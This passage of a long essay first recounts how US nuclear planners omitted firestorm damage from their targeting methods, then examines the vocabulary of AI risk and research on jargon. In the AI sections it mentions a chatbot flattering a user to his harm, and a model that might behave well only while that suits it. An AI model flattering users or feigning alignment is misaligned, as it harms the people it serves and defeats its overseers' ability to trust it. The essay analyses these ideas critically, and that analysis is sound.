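A planner trying to destroy the ordinary buildings of a city of 450 square kilometres would therefore need at least four such bombs if he counted only blast, and perhaps one if he also counted fire. Counting fire would not reduce the number of bombs he needed to destroy missile silos.

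As bombs get larger, the reach of heat grows faster than the reach of blast. The distance at which blast produces a given pressure grows with the cube root of the yield, while the distance at which heat reaches a given intensity grows, ignoring absorption by the air, with the square root. A 64-fold increase in yield, roughly the difference between the Hiroshima bomb and a one-megaton weapon, multiplies the blast distance by four and the heat distance by eight. Counting only blast was therefore a poorer approximation for the large weapons of the 1950s than for the first atomic bombs.

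The 12-kilometre figure is much less certain than the 6.4-kilometre one. Postol called it highly speculative, because at that distance the flash would ignite only curtains and other flimsy things. The overpressure there would be about 2 psi, and the Office of Technology Assessment estimated in *The Effects of Nuclear War* that about 2 per cent of buildings would have serious fires at that pressure. The dispute is over whether such scattered fires would merge.

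One group of researchers modelled fire as spreading from place to place, and concluded that the result depended on too many variables, such as the weather, to predict. Postol and Harold Brode, a physicist who had spent decades studying blast, considered the burning area as a whole. Thousands of fires that start together heat a large volume of air, which rises and draws in air along the ground from every side. This wind fans the fires, which then heat more air. If Postol and Brode are right, a large enough fire creates its own winds, so the weather matters much less.

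### How the blast frame reproduced itself

Eden explains this omission through what she calls an organizational frame, an organisation's settled view of what counts as a problem and as a solution. For the Air Force, the problem was how to knock down a particular structure. Weick (2005), in a review of *Whole World on Fire*, traces this "blast frame" to the interwar doctrine of precision bombing, which came partly from the Army's tradition of marksmanship and the airmen's early job of hitting ships off the coast. Burning down a whole city was a different problem that required different knowledge.

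The focus on blast damage influenced who developed the targeting methods. In *Book Review on Fire*, a 2005 letter to *Physics Today*, Brode confirmed Eden's observation that civil engineers who understood how structures respond to shocks had helped, but no comparable fire experts had taken part. The same focus shaped the surveys of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, where teams had instructions to measure blast damage. Some complained that fire damage was getting in their way, but the teams did record it in detail, so the information was available to anyone who wanted it.

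Tests in Nevada and the Pacific then replaced the Japanese data. Lewis (2005), who had worked on weapons effects since 1951 and planned several tests for the Defense Department, recalled this change in a letter under the same title. The engineers kept their heat and blast experiments separate so that one effect would not interfere with measuring the other. Postol describes houses without gas or electricity that they painted white and fitted with reflective windows and metal blinds. One of them, House No. 1, became famous through photographs of the blast destroying it in March 1953.

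Isolating one cause at a time is good experimental practice. But the results went into a system of "vulnerability numbers", which Air Force intelligence analysts assigned to types of structure and used to predict blast damage. According to Weick, fire had no equivalent until the mid-1980s, so a planner could follow the procedure perfectly and never include it. Officials thought fire too unpredictable to study and spent the research money on blast, which left fire damage hard to predict.

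Lewis thought his colleagues had lapsed into "a sort of 'group-think'", the psychologist Irving Janis's term for what happens when a cohesive group drifts into agreement without testing the alternatives. The details he gives point at least as much to a lack of time. The Atomic Energy Commission controlled the schedule, and the Defense Department's engineers could not finish analysing one test before the next one began.

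### Officials who did mention fire

Some people did consider fire damage, even though planners focused on blast. *It Is Certain There Will be Many Firestorms* (Burr, 2004) collects declassified documents on the subject. In 1952, three RAND analysts wrote that a five-megaton bomb on a city would cause a firestorm out to four miles. People throughout the government, up to President Truman, heard their briefing.

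The most serious challenge came in late 1960, when a new joint planning staff produced the first combined plan for nuclear war. Thomas Gates, the secretary of defense, worried that the staff had inflated its weapons requirements by considering only blast. George Kistiakowsky, President Eisenhower's science adviser, made the same complaint to him. Admiral Arleigh Burke, the head of the Navy, told his senior officers that there would certainly be many firestorms. He also said that the plan's standard for destruction was so high that wrecked installations at Hiroshima, which nobody had ever repaired, would not have met it. Burke had another reason to object, since he regarded the joint staff as an Air Force grab for power.

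Eisenhower's term was about to end, so Gates had no chance to follow up. In June 1961 the planning staff dealt with fire briefly in a study of damage criteria. The staff concluded that firestorms "may or may not occur" and cited Nagasaki as a city that had not had one. Eden, following Postol, disputes the example. She thinks Nagasaki's sloping valley acted like a fireplace and carried the fire uphill.

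In a 1957 letter, John Morse, an assistant to the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, described a Pentagon study that criticised planners for overlooking "bonus" effects and found that smaller weapons could do the same job. He wrote that the Pentagon "rigorously suppressed" the study and destroyed every copy, which suggests something worse than neglect. The letter mentions fallout but not fire, so it is only indirect evidence about the omission of fire damage, although Burr thinks that firestorms would fit its remarks about "cumulative" effects.

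Brode came closest to changing the procedure. In a 1983 study for the Defense Nuclear Agency, he and Richard Small argued that planners could predict fire damage as reliably as blast damage. He then expressed his results as vulnerability numbers so that planners could use them. He won a good deal of support, but budgets shrank, officers moved to other posts and the Soviet threat receded. In the early 1990s Vice Admiral Michael Colley, the planning staff's deputy director, cancelled the research. He told Eden that "fire is gravy" and that "whatever you can get from fire just makes everything worse."

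The Army's Office of Civil Defense was paying for research on how American cities would burn while war planners ignored fire in Soviet ones. The Nautilus Institute's *Lynn Eden/Hal Brode Nuclear Correspondence* lists the papers from a 1967 meeting of these researchers. They covered burning debris, the spread of fire through cities and the danger of mass fires to people.

### Horror, and a question at a briefing

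Planners may have avoided the subject of fire because it was too horrible. Hughes (2006), in *Comments on Lynn Eden's Whole World on Fire*, finds this explanation persuasive and also suggests that officials feared the public's moral repugnance. He wonders whether even Herman Kahn could not face the thought of firestorms, but his evidence is that he found no mention of them in a biography of Kahn.

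Eden considered and rejected both explanations in the book. In *Response to My Critics*, Eden (2006) says she found no particular sensitivity about fire among the military people she studied, and no fear that the public would learn the details of their calculations. The firebombing of Japan also makes squeamishness an unlikely motive, and General Curtis LeMay, who directed it, spoke freely of having "roasted" his targets. Eden concedes that a closer study of high-ranking officers might find more moral concern than she found among those of lower rank.

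Her response also describes briefings on the war plan. An officer would show many slides very quickly, giving the percentage of each type of target that American forces would destroy, and leave little time for questions. At one briefing, an audience member asked, "How many people do you kill?" The briefer replied, "What we're talking about here is counter-military operations", and continued his presentation.

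Eden heard the story in conversation in 1988 and does not name her source, so the exact words may not be reliable. She uses it to show that everyone present understood which questions belonged at a briefing. The term "counter-military operations" helped the briefer avoid the question, but he evidently understood it and could have avoided it just as easily in plain English. Ellsberg had received an answer to much the same question because he asked it in the president's name.

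### Did Eden take sides?

Gusterson, the anthropologist who had studied the Livermore laboratory, objected that Eden took a side in an unsettled scientific dispute. Many sociologists of science hold that a historian should explain true and false beliefs by the same kinds of causes, and should not say that a belief was accepted because it was correct. Gusterson wanted Eden to treat Brode's theory as one contested claim among others. He also suspected that Brode's computer code relied on "knobs", adjustments that might make its results unreliable under untested conditions.

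Eden replied that she had planned to be neutral, but Postol and Brode convinced her. They reasoned from simple physics, their results were consistent with the wartime fires, and Postol could explain what their opponents had got wrong. A colleague advised her that scientists may go on arguing after the evidence has settled a question. She says she never used the quality of the science to explain an outcome in the historical chapters, and she could hardly have done so, because the side she believed had lost. She had not considered the "knobs" when writing the book, but her preliminary inquiries suggested that they mattered less in studies of weapons effects than in weapons design. She admits that the physics could turn out to be wrong.

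If it is wrong, the charge that planners badly underestimated the damage fails. But her account of the routines would still hold, because the planners reached their conclusion without studying fire as thoroughly as blast. Uncertainty doesn't justify leaving fire out either, since neither side in the dispute believed that fire would do no damage.

Reviewing *Whole World on Fire* for *Physics Today*, the physicist Peter Zimmerman (2005) made a different criticism, accusing Eden of seeing a conspiracy where there was only "government at work as usual". He wrote that specialists had always known about fire, and that Hans Bethe had published maps of it in *Scientific American* in 1950. Planners left it out, he argued, because no one could calculate it reliably until the 1980s.

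Eden (2005) answered in *Book Review on Fire* that she had argued vigorously against explaining the omission by organisational interests, let alone conspiracy. She also pointed out that Zimmerman had misdescribed her opening example, which was a 300-kiloton bomb 1,500 feet above the Pentagon, not a 100-kiloton bomb on the ground. In a reply also titled *Book Review on Fire* (2005), Zimmerman apologised for the mistake and allowed that "perhaps" he should not have said she saw a conspiracy. He still objected to the example because a burst at 1,500 feet causes blast damage over a smaller area than one at about 5,000 feet, which makes fire look more important. Brode thought the lower height reasonable for attacking a building with several underground floors. The objection does not affect Postol's one-megaton comparison, which uses bursts well above 5,000 feet.

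The two disagreed less than their tone suggests. Zimmerman agreed that very large weapons are mainly incendiaries, and that the targeting agencies failed to change for five decades "even when new and good information was provided". Lewis and Brode, who had both worked inside the system, denied any conspiracy and praised the book. Eden (2005), in a final letter, said she had written about professionals, not heroes or scoundrels, and that their attention to some problems had kept them from seeing others.

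### Smoke and the climate

People outside war planning raised a related question about fire. In 1982 the atmospheric chemists Paul Crutzen and John Birks calculated that smoke from a nuclear war could block much of the sunlight over the northern hemisphere. In December 1983 Richard Turco, Carl Sagan and three colleagues estimated that the smoke could cause months of freezing temperatures, an effect they called nuclear winter.

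They published in scientific journals, so other researchers could test the claim immediately. By 1986 some climate modellers had found a milder cooling. The Defense Department acknowledged the possibility in a 1985 report to Congress but saw no reason to change its policy. Scientists still disagree about how much smoke would rise and how long it would stay up. Since 2007 some have calculated that even a nuclear war between India and Pakistan would have severe effects.

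The outsiders had put a new question on the public agenda within two years, but it concerned their own subject, the atmosphere. Postol noted in 1986 that the smoke had attracted considerable attention, while nobody had comprehensively assessed what the fires would do to the people in them. The outsiders also could not change the planners' procedures. CISAC's *Underestimating nuclear weapons' effects can cause tragic repetition of past errors* summarises Eden's argument that "understanding by physicists is not enough", because the knowledge has to enter the algorithms that planners use.

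### Routines and jargon

The first part of the four-part test for an omitted question is that the question mattered, and the fire question clearly did. Colley's view that fire could be ignored because the attack was already devastating may hold for an all-out attack, but it is a bad argument about a limited one. Postol estimated that a very limited attack on industry might kill two to three times as many people as the government predicted for an attack aimed at the population. A president who chose the smaller attack to spare lives would have been badly misinformed.

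It passes the second part as well, since officials did ask about fire in the 1950s and in 1960. Zimmerman is probably right that they could not have calculated fire damage well then. But they could have burned some of the test houses, and they lost that chance when the 1963 treaty banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere.

The third part is whether anyone failed to pursue the question, and the answer depends on the group and the period. Civil defence researchers pursued it, but war planners did not until the 1980s. The Defense Nuclear Agency then paid for a serious answer, so Colley's cancellation was a rejection of the question, not an omission.

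The fourth part requires that language or gatekeeping explain the neglect. Colley's decision fits the definition of gatekeeping, but it came after more than forty years in which the planners had hardly needed to turn anyone away. Jargon explains little of the neglect in those years. "Firestorm" was an ordinary word, Burke and Kistiakowsky used plain terms, and the planning staff understood them well enough to disagree. Translating the staff's manuals into everyday English would not have given it numbers for fire. Brode made progress when he put his findings into vulnerability numbers, much as Cohn got a hearing when she learned to speak like the analysts. But he also brought new physics, so it is hard to say how much the format helped.

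Routine is the better explanation, and it can narrow a field's questions without anyone intending it. Bakich notes in a short review of *Whole World on Fire* that routines become most rigid when failing to change does no immediate harm. No war exposed the planners' error, and the error left them with more weapons. The main gap in Eden's case is the lack of a comparison with other countries. She asked historians about British planning but didn't go into the archives, and retired Russian generals gave her unclear answers. If planners who had never been taught precision bombing also left out fire, the difficulty of predicting fire damage would seem a larger part of the explanation.

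## What the vocabulary of AI risk includes and leaves out

The nuclear planners all understood the word "firestorm" and still left fire out of their calculations. The vocabulary of AI risk is less settled. "Safety" and "alignment" look like ordinary English, but their meanings have shifted several times since about 2015, and people who use them often disagree about what they cover. It is much easier to check what a definition includes and excludes than to show that a word changed what people studied.

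### How "safety" and "alignment" moved

David Krueger, the AI professor who asked safety researchers why they avoided the usual journals, has long worried about extinction and was a founding research director of the British government's AI Safety Institute. In *“Alignment” and “Safety”, part one*, he says that people who shared his worry adopted the term "AI safety" around 2015. He thinks they wanted to make their concern respectable by grouping it with uncontroversial problems, such as stopping self-driving cars from crashing. This partly worked, in that Yarin Gal, the institute's other research director, called himself an AI safety researcher but not an "AI existential safety" researcher. Krueger's community had popularised the longer term because "AI safety" had become too broad for them.

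Around the same time, others in that community began to use "alignment" for the narrower problem of keeping a superintelligent system from pursuing goals at odds with those of its makers or of humanity. In his 2021 doctoral thesis, Krueger described "AI alignment" as the more popular term and the one more specific to existential risk. The connotations of "alignment" and "safety" have since nearly reversed. A researcher recently told him, "I just do alignment, not that crazy safety stuff".

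People also used to speak of "short-term" safety, which covered discrimination and car crashes, and "long-term" safety, which covered extinction. Using these terms meant assuming that extinction was a distant problem, a view Krueger never held.

In *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2*, Krueger attributes the change in the meaning of "alignment" to GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020. GPT-3 had learned only to predict the next piece of text. If a user typed a list of fruits with their French names and stopped after "Apple", it would supply "Pomme", but it did not follow instructions. It could already translate, and alignment techniques taught it to do so on request, which made it a product. Researchers who had dismissed alignment as nonsense took it up almost immediately and began to use the word for getting a language model to do what people want. Krueger objects that the original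 problem was getting a system to *want* to do what people want, since it might otherwise behave well only as long as that suits it.

This is one man's recollection, and he attributes motives to a whole community. But he belongs to that community, and his story that it chose the word for respectability doesn't flatter it. He also thinks the loose uses of "alignment" all make the situation look better than it is. *What is 'AI alignment'?* (Snoswell, 2023) makes nearly the opposite complaint, that people who look at safety through alignment miss present harms such as bias and the exploitation of workers.

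Policymakers also use "safety" to mean different things. Wang compares the White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which treats discrimination as a safety problem, with a 2024 California bill that mainly concerned mass casualties and very large financial losses. A model could meet one standard and fail the other. Wang calls safety a "boundary object", something that lets groups work together without agreeing on a definition. This helps them pass laws or hold summits, but they may not notice that they are answering different questions.

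### Which research counts

Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue for a simple definition, under which a project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from the development and use of AI systems. They think many safety researchers would probably accept this definition if asked. But researchers may not apply it when they decide what counts as AI safety, and Harding and Kirk-Giannini describe two trends in the field that conflict with it.

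Many researchers treat catastrophe as the real subject of AI safety. Harding and Kirk-Giannini quote the Alignment Forum's explanation that it exists because misaligned AI may be the greatest risk civilisation has faced. They also quote a 2021 paper by researchers from Berkeley, Google and OpenAI, which defines the field as making AI more beneficial "with emphasis on long-term and long-tail risks". Other researchers treat AI safety as a branch of safety engineering, whose practitioners look for hazards in a system, estimate how likely each one is and recommend ways to reduce the total risk. If work had to use engineering methods to count as AI safety, the field would lose proposals for licensing AI models and Bostrom's arguments about superintelligence, from which it grew. The two views therefore conflict with each other and with the simple definition.

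Harding and Kirk-Giannini defend their definition partly by pointing to shared causes. A language model produces hate speech and bomb-making instructions for the same reason, the text it learned from, so dividing "social" from "catastrophic" harm separates people who are working on the same mechanism. They also describe a subtle form of gatekeeping. Suppose two teams run similar experiments on a current model, and one adds that the result should carry over to more powerful systems. If safety means preventing future catastrophes, only that team has done safety research, even though the added claim is not one of its findings. Most people who make such claims already share that outlook.

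Under the simple definition, work on bias, misinformation and privacy counts as AI safety. Harding and Kirk-Giannini want it presented at the same conferences as work on catastrophe, and want AI companies to stop keeping separate "ethics" and "safety" teams.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini's practical argument is weaker than their argument about causes. They imagine one research community that ranks projects purely by how much harm each would prevent, and others that do the same but exclude some projects in advance. The first is bound to do at least as well, because Harding and Kirk-Giannini assume it can tell how much harm a project would prevent. Real funders usually can't, and when a danger has never occurred, a field set aside for it may be the only way to keep anyone working on it. They reply that work on catastrophe would keep its priority if it deserved it, though they suspect it would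 not. They also selected their quotations instead of sampling them, so they have shown that the narrow usage exists but not how common it is.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini acknowledge that even the simple definition leaves a good deal out. Questions about who may legitimately hold power over AI are not naturally about reducing harm, and accountability is mainly a matter of justice for people who have already been hurt. Allan Brooks's question about how to hold a chatbot's makers accountable would therefore fall largely outside AI safety even if everyone adopted the broadest definition. In a footnote, Harding and Kirk-Giannini add that safety researchers take for granted that an outcome is harmful and that someone can measure whether it has happened. Scholars who dispute either assumption often work outside the field.

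### Two institutes with new names

In 2025 two governments removed the word "safety" from the names of the institutes they had set up to test AI models. In Britain the word had never determined which risks the government would examine. For its 2023 summit on AI safety, the UK government chose to focus on misuse and loss of control, and left bias, misinformation and job losses to existing international bodies. But the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (November 2023) listed four areas that the new institute's early tests would probably cover, including "societal impacts", which covered privacy, psychological effects, biased outputs and systemic discrimination. The institute would also cover security.

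The UK government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025. The announcement, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, promised a new team on criminal misuse and said the institute would not focus "on bias or freedom of speech". In the same document, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said the institute's work "won't change", and the institute's chair said it had focused on security from the start. If they were right, the institute had given little attention to bias even while "safety" was in its name.

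Ten days later, Kyle (2025) wrote to the chair of a parliamentary committee that other programmes in his department dealt with bias. He added that the government could not ignore risks from the models themselves, as opposed to criminals who misuse them. So concern about loss of control remained, under a name that seems to refer to something else. The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* reported objections to the change, and the AI Now Institute (2025), a research group critical of the industry, criticised the turn towards defence.

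The original plan included psychological effects, but neither the announcement nor the letter mentions them. Brooks began to experience such effects three months later. The institute's current mission, according to the AI Security Institute's *About us* page, is to help governments understand "the risks posed by advanced AI", a phrase broad enough to include psychological effects. Finding out whether the institute dropped the subject would require looking at what it tests.

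The American change went further. In May 2024, the US Department of Commerce's *U.S. Secretary of Commerce Gina Raimondo Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety* set out goals for advancing the science of AI safety. Raimondo spoke of working with civil society and wanted societies that uphold human rights to write the rules on AI. In June 2025 her successor, Howard Lutnick, renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) lists the centre's tasks without using the word "safety". They include serving as industry's main contact in the government, looking for hidden backdoors in adversaries' AI systems, and guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments. Its tests of dangerous capabilities would focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity,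 and chemical weapons".

The word "demonstrable" probably matters more than the new name. It favours hazards that someone can test for today over those that people infer from an argument about future systems. Loss of control is not among the examples.

Observers disagreed about how much had changed. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, saw the same core mission under a new name, while Carvao (2025) saw a shift from long-term risk and public accountability to speed and global competition. Both may be partly right, because the centre could keep testing models for dangerous capabilities while the government's reasons for doing so changed. By November 2026, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. These changes restrict what outsiders can ask far more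 than the new name does.

### What companies mean by "safety"

In *What is Safety?*, De, Lima and Zou (2026) studied 75 public documents from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They searched each company's website for seven words (harm, responsibility, trust, safety, transparency, accountability and mitigation) and collected the top 25 results. Thirty-eight were updates on matters such as policies and committees, 28 were opinion pieces and the rest were guidance or research. The researchers used critical discourse analysis, a kind of close reading that looks for ways language makes an arrangement of power seem natural. Two of them developed labels for passages, and one of those two applied the labels to all the documents.

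De and colleagues found that the AI companies they studied spread responsibility for safety among themselves, their users, governments and civil society, but rarely made clear who would answer for harm. The companies supported some regulation on their own terms. Anthropic wanted it to be as "surgical" as possible, and Google warned that the wrong liability rules might "place unfair blame, stifle innovation, or even reduce safety". Companies also compared their testing with radiation monitoring at nuclear power stations and flight tests for new aircraft. De and colleagues think these comparisons lend the companies authority. The comparisons could also embarrass the companies, because governments license reactors and aircraft and can order operators to stop using them.

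The finding about accountability is the most useful because a reader could refute it. A few documents in which a company said whom it would compensate, and for what, would count against it. It is less surprising that responsibility was a prominent theme, since the researchers had searched for the word. They also didn't compare the documents with those of another industry, and drug or car manufacturers may write in much the same way.

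De and colleagues' claims about the purpose of the language are harder to test. Google wrote that for some uses of AI, leaving the standards to companies "would be undemocratic". De and colleagues interpret this as reinforcing Google's authority over everything else. They may be right, but if claiming power and disclaiming it both count as building authority, no document could count against their interpretation. They acknowledge that their readings are interpretive and that they saw no internal documents. To learn why a company published a particular sentence, a researcher would need earlier drafts, or testimony like that of the former OpenAI employee who described how staff searched papers for unflattering implications.

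### Alignment, p(doom) and threat models

The word "alignment" makes it easy to ask whether a system does what its developer intended. It also adds precision by separating what a system can do from what it is disposed to do. Specialists divide the problem further into "outer alignment", which is whether the training rewards the right behaviour, and "inner alignment", which is whether the system comes to pursue what the training rewards. The distinction matters because correcting the reward may do little to fix a system that has learned some other goal.

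The language of alignment makes it harder to ask whose intentions a system should follow. A system could be perfectly aligned with a company that cares only about profit. Krueger adds that calling a model "aligned" makes alignment sound all-or-nothing, when no existing system is perfectly aligned and nobody knows how much alignment is enough. The word also blurs the difference between aligning a system and being able to tell whether it is aligned. He calls the latter the assurance problem and thinks it may be the harder of the two. But Krueger is an insider who has used the word for years, and it has not stopped him from thinking of these points or explaining them in plain English.

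"P(doom)", the probability a person assigns to an AI catastrophe, makes it easy to ask how worried people are and to compare their answers. A number is more precise than "a real possibility", which might mean 1 per cent to one listener and 40 per cent to another. It also makes it easier to see when somebody has changed their mind. But the precision is partly false unless people also agree on a date and on what counts as doom. Someone who means extinction will give a lower figure than someone who includes a permanent loss of human influence, even if both expect the same future. There is also no series of past cases from which to derive the number, a point Rapoport made about nuclear war.

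A single figure also doesn't show whether anyone could reduce the danger. One person might think the risk is 10 per cent whatever governments do. Another might think it is 2 per cent with strict regulation and 18 per cent without, and consider strict regulation as likely as not, so her estimate is also 10 per cent. They have the same p(doom), but only she has a reason to campaign for regulation. Nor does the term help to answer who is entitled to impose a 10 per cent risk on everyone else.

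A "threat model", in the sense Harding and Kirk-Giannini take from security research, describes an imagined attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. Evaluators use one in red-teaming, where they play an ill-intentioned user and try to make a model misbehave. The threat model lets them ask whether a particular kind of person could get a model to help with a task such as making a dangerous chemical. Without one, the claim that a safeguard works means very little, because a filter that stops a curious teenager may not stop a trained chemist with a month to spare. Two laboratories can also compare their results only if they assumed similar attackers.

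Harm without an attacker does not fit this pattern. Brooks was not trying to break anything, and a red team that only imitated malicious users would probably never have had a conversation like his. AI safety researchers also use "threat model" more loosely, for any route from an AI system to a harm, so they could write one for flattery. But a tester who starts by imagining an attacker is unlikely to ask about flattery.

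### Rewriting a company's statement

Cohn asked whose gains and losses the strategists' missile calculation counted, and found that the reference point was the weapons. The same question applies to a statement that OpenAI published when GPT-4 was its latest model, which De and colleagues quote. OpenAI wrote that "there is a limit to what we can learn in a lab", and that it could not predict all the ways people would benefit from its technology or abuse it. It said it would therefore release new systems gradually, with safeguards, to a growing number of people, and improve them using what it learned.

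The thing that gains in this account is the product. With the affected people as its subject, the passage might read:

> More and more people will use a system before anyone knows all the ways it could hurt them. Some may be harmed in ways nobody foresaw, and what happens to them will make later users safer.

Readers of this version are more likely to ask whether the early users know about the arrangement and what the company owes those who are hurt. The lines about what OpenAI could not predict mention people only as benefiting from the technology or abusing it, which leaves out Brooks, who did neither.

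The rewriting is selective too, because it leaves out the safeguards and the people who benefit. A third version could begin with a patient whose illness the system helped to identify. Cohn's stricter test was whether changing the number of victims would change the conclusion. In its argument for gradual release, OpenAI does not say how many people would have to be injured for release to be wrong. But releasing a system to a few people first does limit how many an unforeseen fault can reach, so the reasoning did include the people in danger to some extent.

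### Do the words follow the interests?

A sceptic could accept all of this and still deny that vocabulary narrows anything, arguing that people choose words to suit their interests and change them when those interests change. Much of the evidence fits this view. On Krueger's account, researchers adopted "AI safety" to gain respectability. Both institutes dropped "safety" from their names after a change of government, and ministers announced the new priorities together with the new names. "Alignment" became popular when it helped companies to sell chatbots, and The Gradient's *The Artificiality of Alignment* argues that much alignment research amounts to "building a product that people will pay for". Cohn herself came to suspect that strategic language was mostly a gloss on decisions that officials had made for other reasons.

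Krueger's history also contains the best evidence on the other side. The people who broadened "AI safety" wanted allies, but the change had consequences they didn't want. It brought in researchers like Gal who did not describe their work as existential safety, and the founders then needed a new phrase for their original subject. Even so, Gal might have studied the same problems under another label.

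To show that words change questions, a textual study would need a change of wording that came before the change in questions and had an unrelated cause, as well as a similar group that kept the old wording. When the British institute was renamed in February 2025, Kyle changed its instructions along with its name. A researcher could compare what it tested before and after that date with what the AI safety institutes in Japan, Canada and Singapore tested, but could not separate the effect of the new name from that of the new instructions.

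A better case might be a journal that makes its authors choose from a fixed list of topics and then revises the list for technical reasons. If its authors began to ask different questions and those at a comparable journal did not, the revised list would be a plausible cause. The researcher would have to identify the questions by what each paper measured and whom it studied, because otherwise a paper that only replaced "safety" with "security" would be counted as asking a new question.

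## Experiments and citation data on jargon

An experimenter can change a text's wording while keeping its subject the same, which is impossible when studying the history of a word like "alignment". Most experiments on jargon have tested members of the public reading about science.

### Readers with and without jargon

Bullock, Colón Amill and colleagues (2019), in *Jargon as a barrier to effective science communication*, recruited 650 American adults online and gave each of them three short paragraphs, on self-driving cars, surgical robots and the 3D printing of living tissue. They randomly assigned about half to versions with ten technical terms in each paragraph, and the rest to versions with simpler wording. Ohio State University's *The use of jargon kills people’s interest in science, politics* (2020) gives an example. In the jargon version, the surgical robot works "because of AI integration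 through motion scaling and tremor reduction", while in the plain version it works because of "programming that makes the robot's movements more precise and less shaky". The plain wording is much easier to read, but it doesn't mention that the robot uses AI.

Readers rated the plain versions easier than the jargon versions, with averages of 5.27 and 4.57 on a seven-point scale. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen reader of the plain text would find it easier than a randomly chosen reader of the jargon about 69% of the time. Half of the participants could see a definition by moving the mouse over a term, but this made no measurable difference to how easy they found the text. However, they had to choose to look, and Bullock and colleagues did not test how much anyone understood.

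The effect on opinions was much smaller. Jargon lowered the ease rating by 0.70 points. Each point of ease was associated with 0.31 points less resistance to the message, and each point of resistance with 0.39 points less support for the technology. Multiplying the three gives a loss of support of about 0.08 points out of seven. Bullock and colleagues call this a large effect, but they base that on the 21 per cent of variation in support explained by their whole statistical model, which includes differences in resistance that had nothing to do with jargon. They also randomly assigned only the wording, so some readers may have found the text hard to read because they already disliked the technology.

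*The Effects of Jargon on Processing Fluency, Self-Perceptions, and Scientific Engagement* (2020), by Hillary Shulman and the same colleagues, uses other answers from these 650 people, so it is not an independent replication. Readers of the jargon versions were less interested in science and felt less informed about it and less qualified to discuss it, whether or not they could look up the terms. Shulman told Ohio State University that difficult words are a signal "that tells people that they don't belong". This looks like expert enclosure, although no gatekeeper had turned these readers away.

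Urgency may remove the effect of jargon. Shulman and Bullock (2020), in *Don't dumb it down*, tested 393 people in the first weeks of the American lockdowns. Jargon lowered the ease rating by 0.74 points for a text about federal emergency policy and by 0.47 for one about flood risk, but made no detectable difference for one about COVID-19. Shulman and Bullock think frightened people make the effort to understand. Another explanation is that by late March 2020 people had already been hearing the COVID terms on the news.

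Plain wording could also have drawbacks. Fick, Rudolph and Hendriks (2025), in *Jargon avoidance in the public communication of science*, point out that readers of a text without jargon might overestimate how well they understand the subject and think less of the author's expertise.

### When jargon hides a gap

The experiments in Cruz and Lombrozo's *How laypeople evaluate scientific explanations containing jargon* (2025) come closest to showing why someone might fail to ask a question. There were nine, with 6,698 participants in all. In the first, people rated circular explanations, which only restate what they are supposed to explain. One was that scented candles cause bladder cancer by causing changes in the replication of bladder cells. Adding jargon such as "specifically, changing base excision repair" raised readers' satisfaction by 0.68 points on a seven-point scale, even though it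 gave them no reason they could follow. Jargon did not make already complete explanations more satisfying.

Cruz and Lombrozo propose that people notice the gap in a circular explanation when it is in plain words, but assume that an unfamiliar term fills it. Readers rated the versions with jargon as having fewer gaps, which supports this, and the effect persisted when the researchers made up the terms (such as "dryholysis"). It shrank but did not disappear when people had to answer a follow-up question that the explanation should have equipped them to answer. It also shrank when people wrote their own explanation.

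A similar sentence about AI might be "The chatbot flattered him because it was misaligned". If "misaligned" means only that the system did something its makers did not intend, the sentence explains almost nothing, though a reader may assume that specialists know the rest. Applying Cruz and Lombrozo's findings to AI is an extrapolation, since they used topics such as candles, crushed candy and food waste. They also measured satisfaction, and a satisfied reader might still ask a question. They say that deferring to experts is often sensible for people who cannot check a claim themselves.

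In a workplace experiment described in ExpertFile's *Workplace jargon hurts employee morale, collaboration, study finds*, older workers found a message full of jargon harder to process but were more likely to say they would ask for more information. Younger workers who were confused by the jargon were less likely to say they would ask or share what they knew. If newcomers to a research field behave the same way, the people with the freshest questions may be the least likely to raise them. But the workers reported only what they intended to do, and their questions would have been requests for clarification, not research proposals.

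### Jargon and citations

Martínez and Mammola (2021), in *Specialized terminology reduces the number of citations of scientific papers*, analysed 21,486 articles on caves. They chose the subject because it attracts researchers from many disciplines, such as geology, zoology and anthropology, each with its own terms. Articles with a higher proportion of jargon in the title and abstract received significantly fewer citations.

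The title claims more than a correlation can establish. A paper about one family of cave beetles needs more specialised words than a paper about caves in general, and would have fewer potential readers even if it were written in plain English. *Title, abstract and keywords*, a guide for researchers, points out that papers that use common terms are also easier to find in a database search. The result also conflicts with some other citation data. *Ten Simple (Empirical) Rules for Writing Science* (2015) reports that following half of the usual advice about writing abstracts, including the advice to be brief and clear, is associated with fewer citations.

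A much larger study helps to explain the disagreement. In *Words as Gatekeepers*, Lucy, Dodge and colleagues (2022) scored the words in 12 million abstracts by how specific they are to a subfield, and counted any word scoring above 0.1 as jargon. The score is log(*p*/*q*) divided by −log(*j*), where *p* is the word's share of the subfield's text, *q* is its share of all the text, and *j* is its uses in that subfield as a share of all the words in all the text. Suppose a subfield supplies one in every 300 words. A term that makes up one word in 1,000 there and one in 100,000 overall scores about 0.37. If the same term were only twice as common there as overall, it would score under 0.06.

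They also used a language model to separate the meanings of common words. "Bias", for example, means a voltage in electronics and an error in climatology. In AI risk, a simple count of rare terms would miss "safety" and "alignment", which are common words with specialist meanings.

The relationship between jargon and citations differed by field. Both specialised words and ordinary words used in specialised senses were associated with fewer citations in environmental science, as in cave research, but with more in mathematics, sociology and political science. In computer science, the coefficients imply that an abstract with ten percentage points more specialised words received roughly 8 per cent fewer citations, while one with ten points more ordinary words in specialised senses received roughly 7 per cent more.

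The pattern was more consistent for influence outside a paper's own subfield. Lucy and colleagues measured this with an index that rises when the citing papers come from more subfields, are spread more evenly among them, and come from subfields less related to one another. Papers with more specialised words tended to score lower in all 19 broad fields, and those with more specialised word senses tended to score lower in most of them, including computer science. If that holds for AI safety, the field's vocabulary could help a paper among colleagues but make researchers in law or sociology less likely to build on it. Lucy and colleagues stress that their results, too, are associations.

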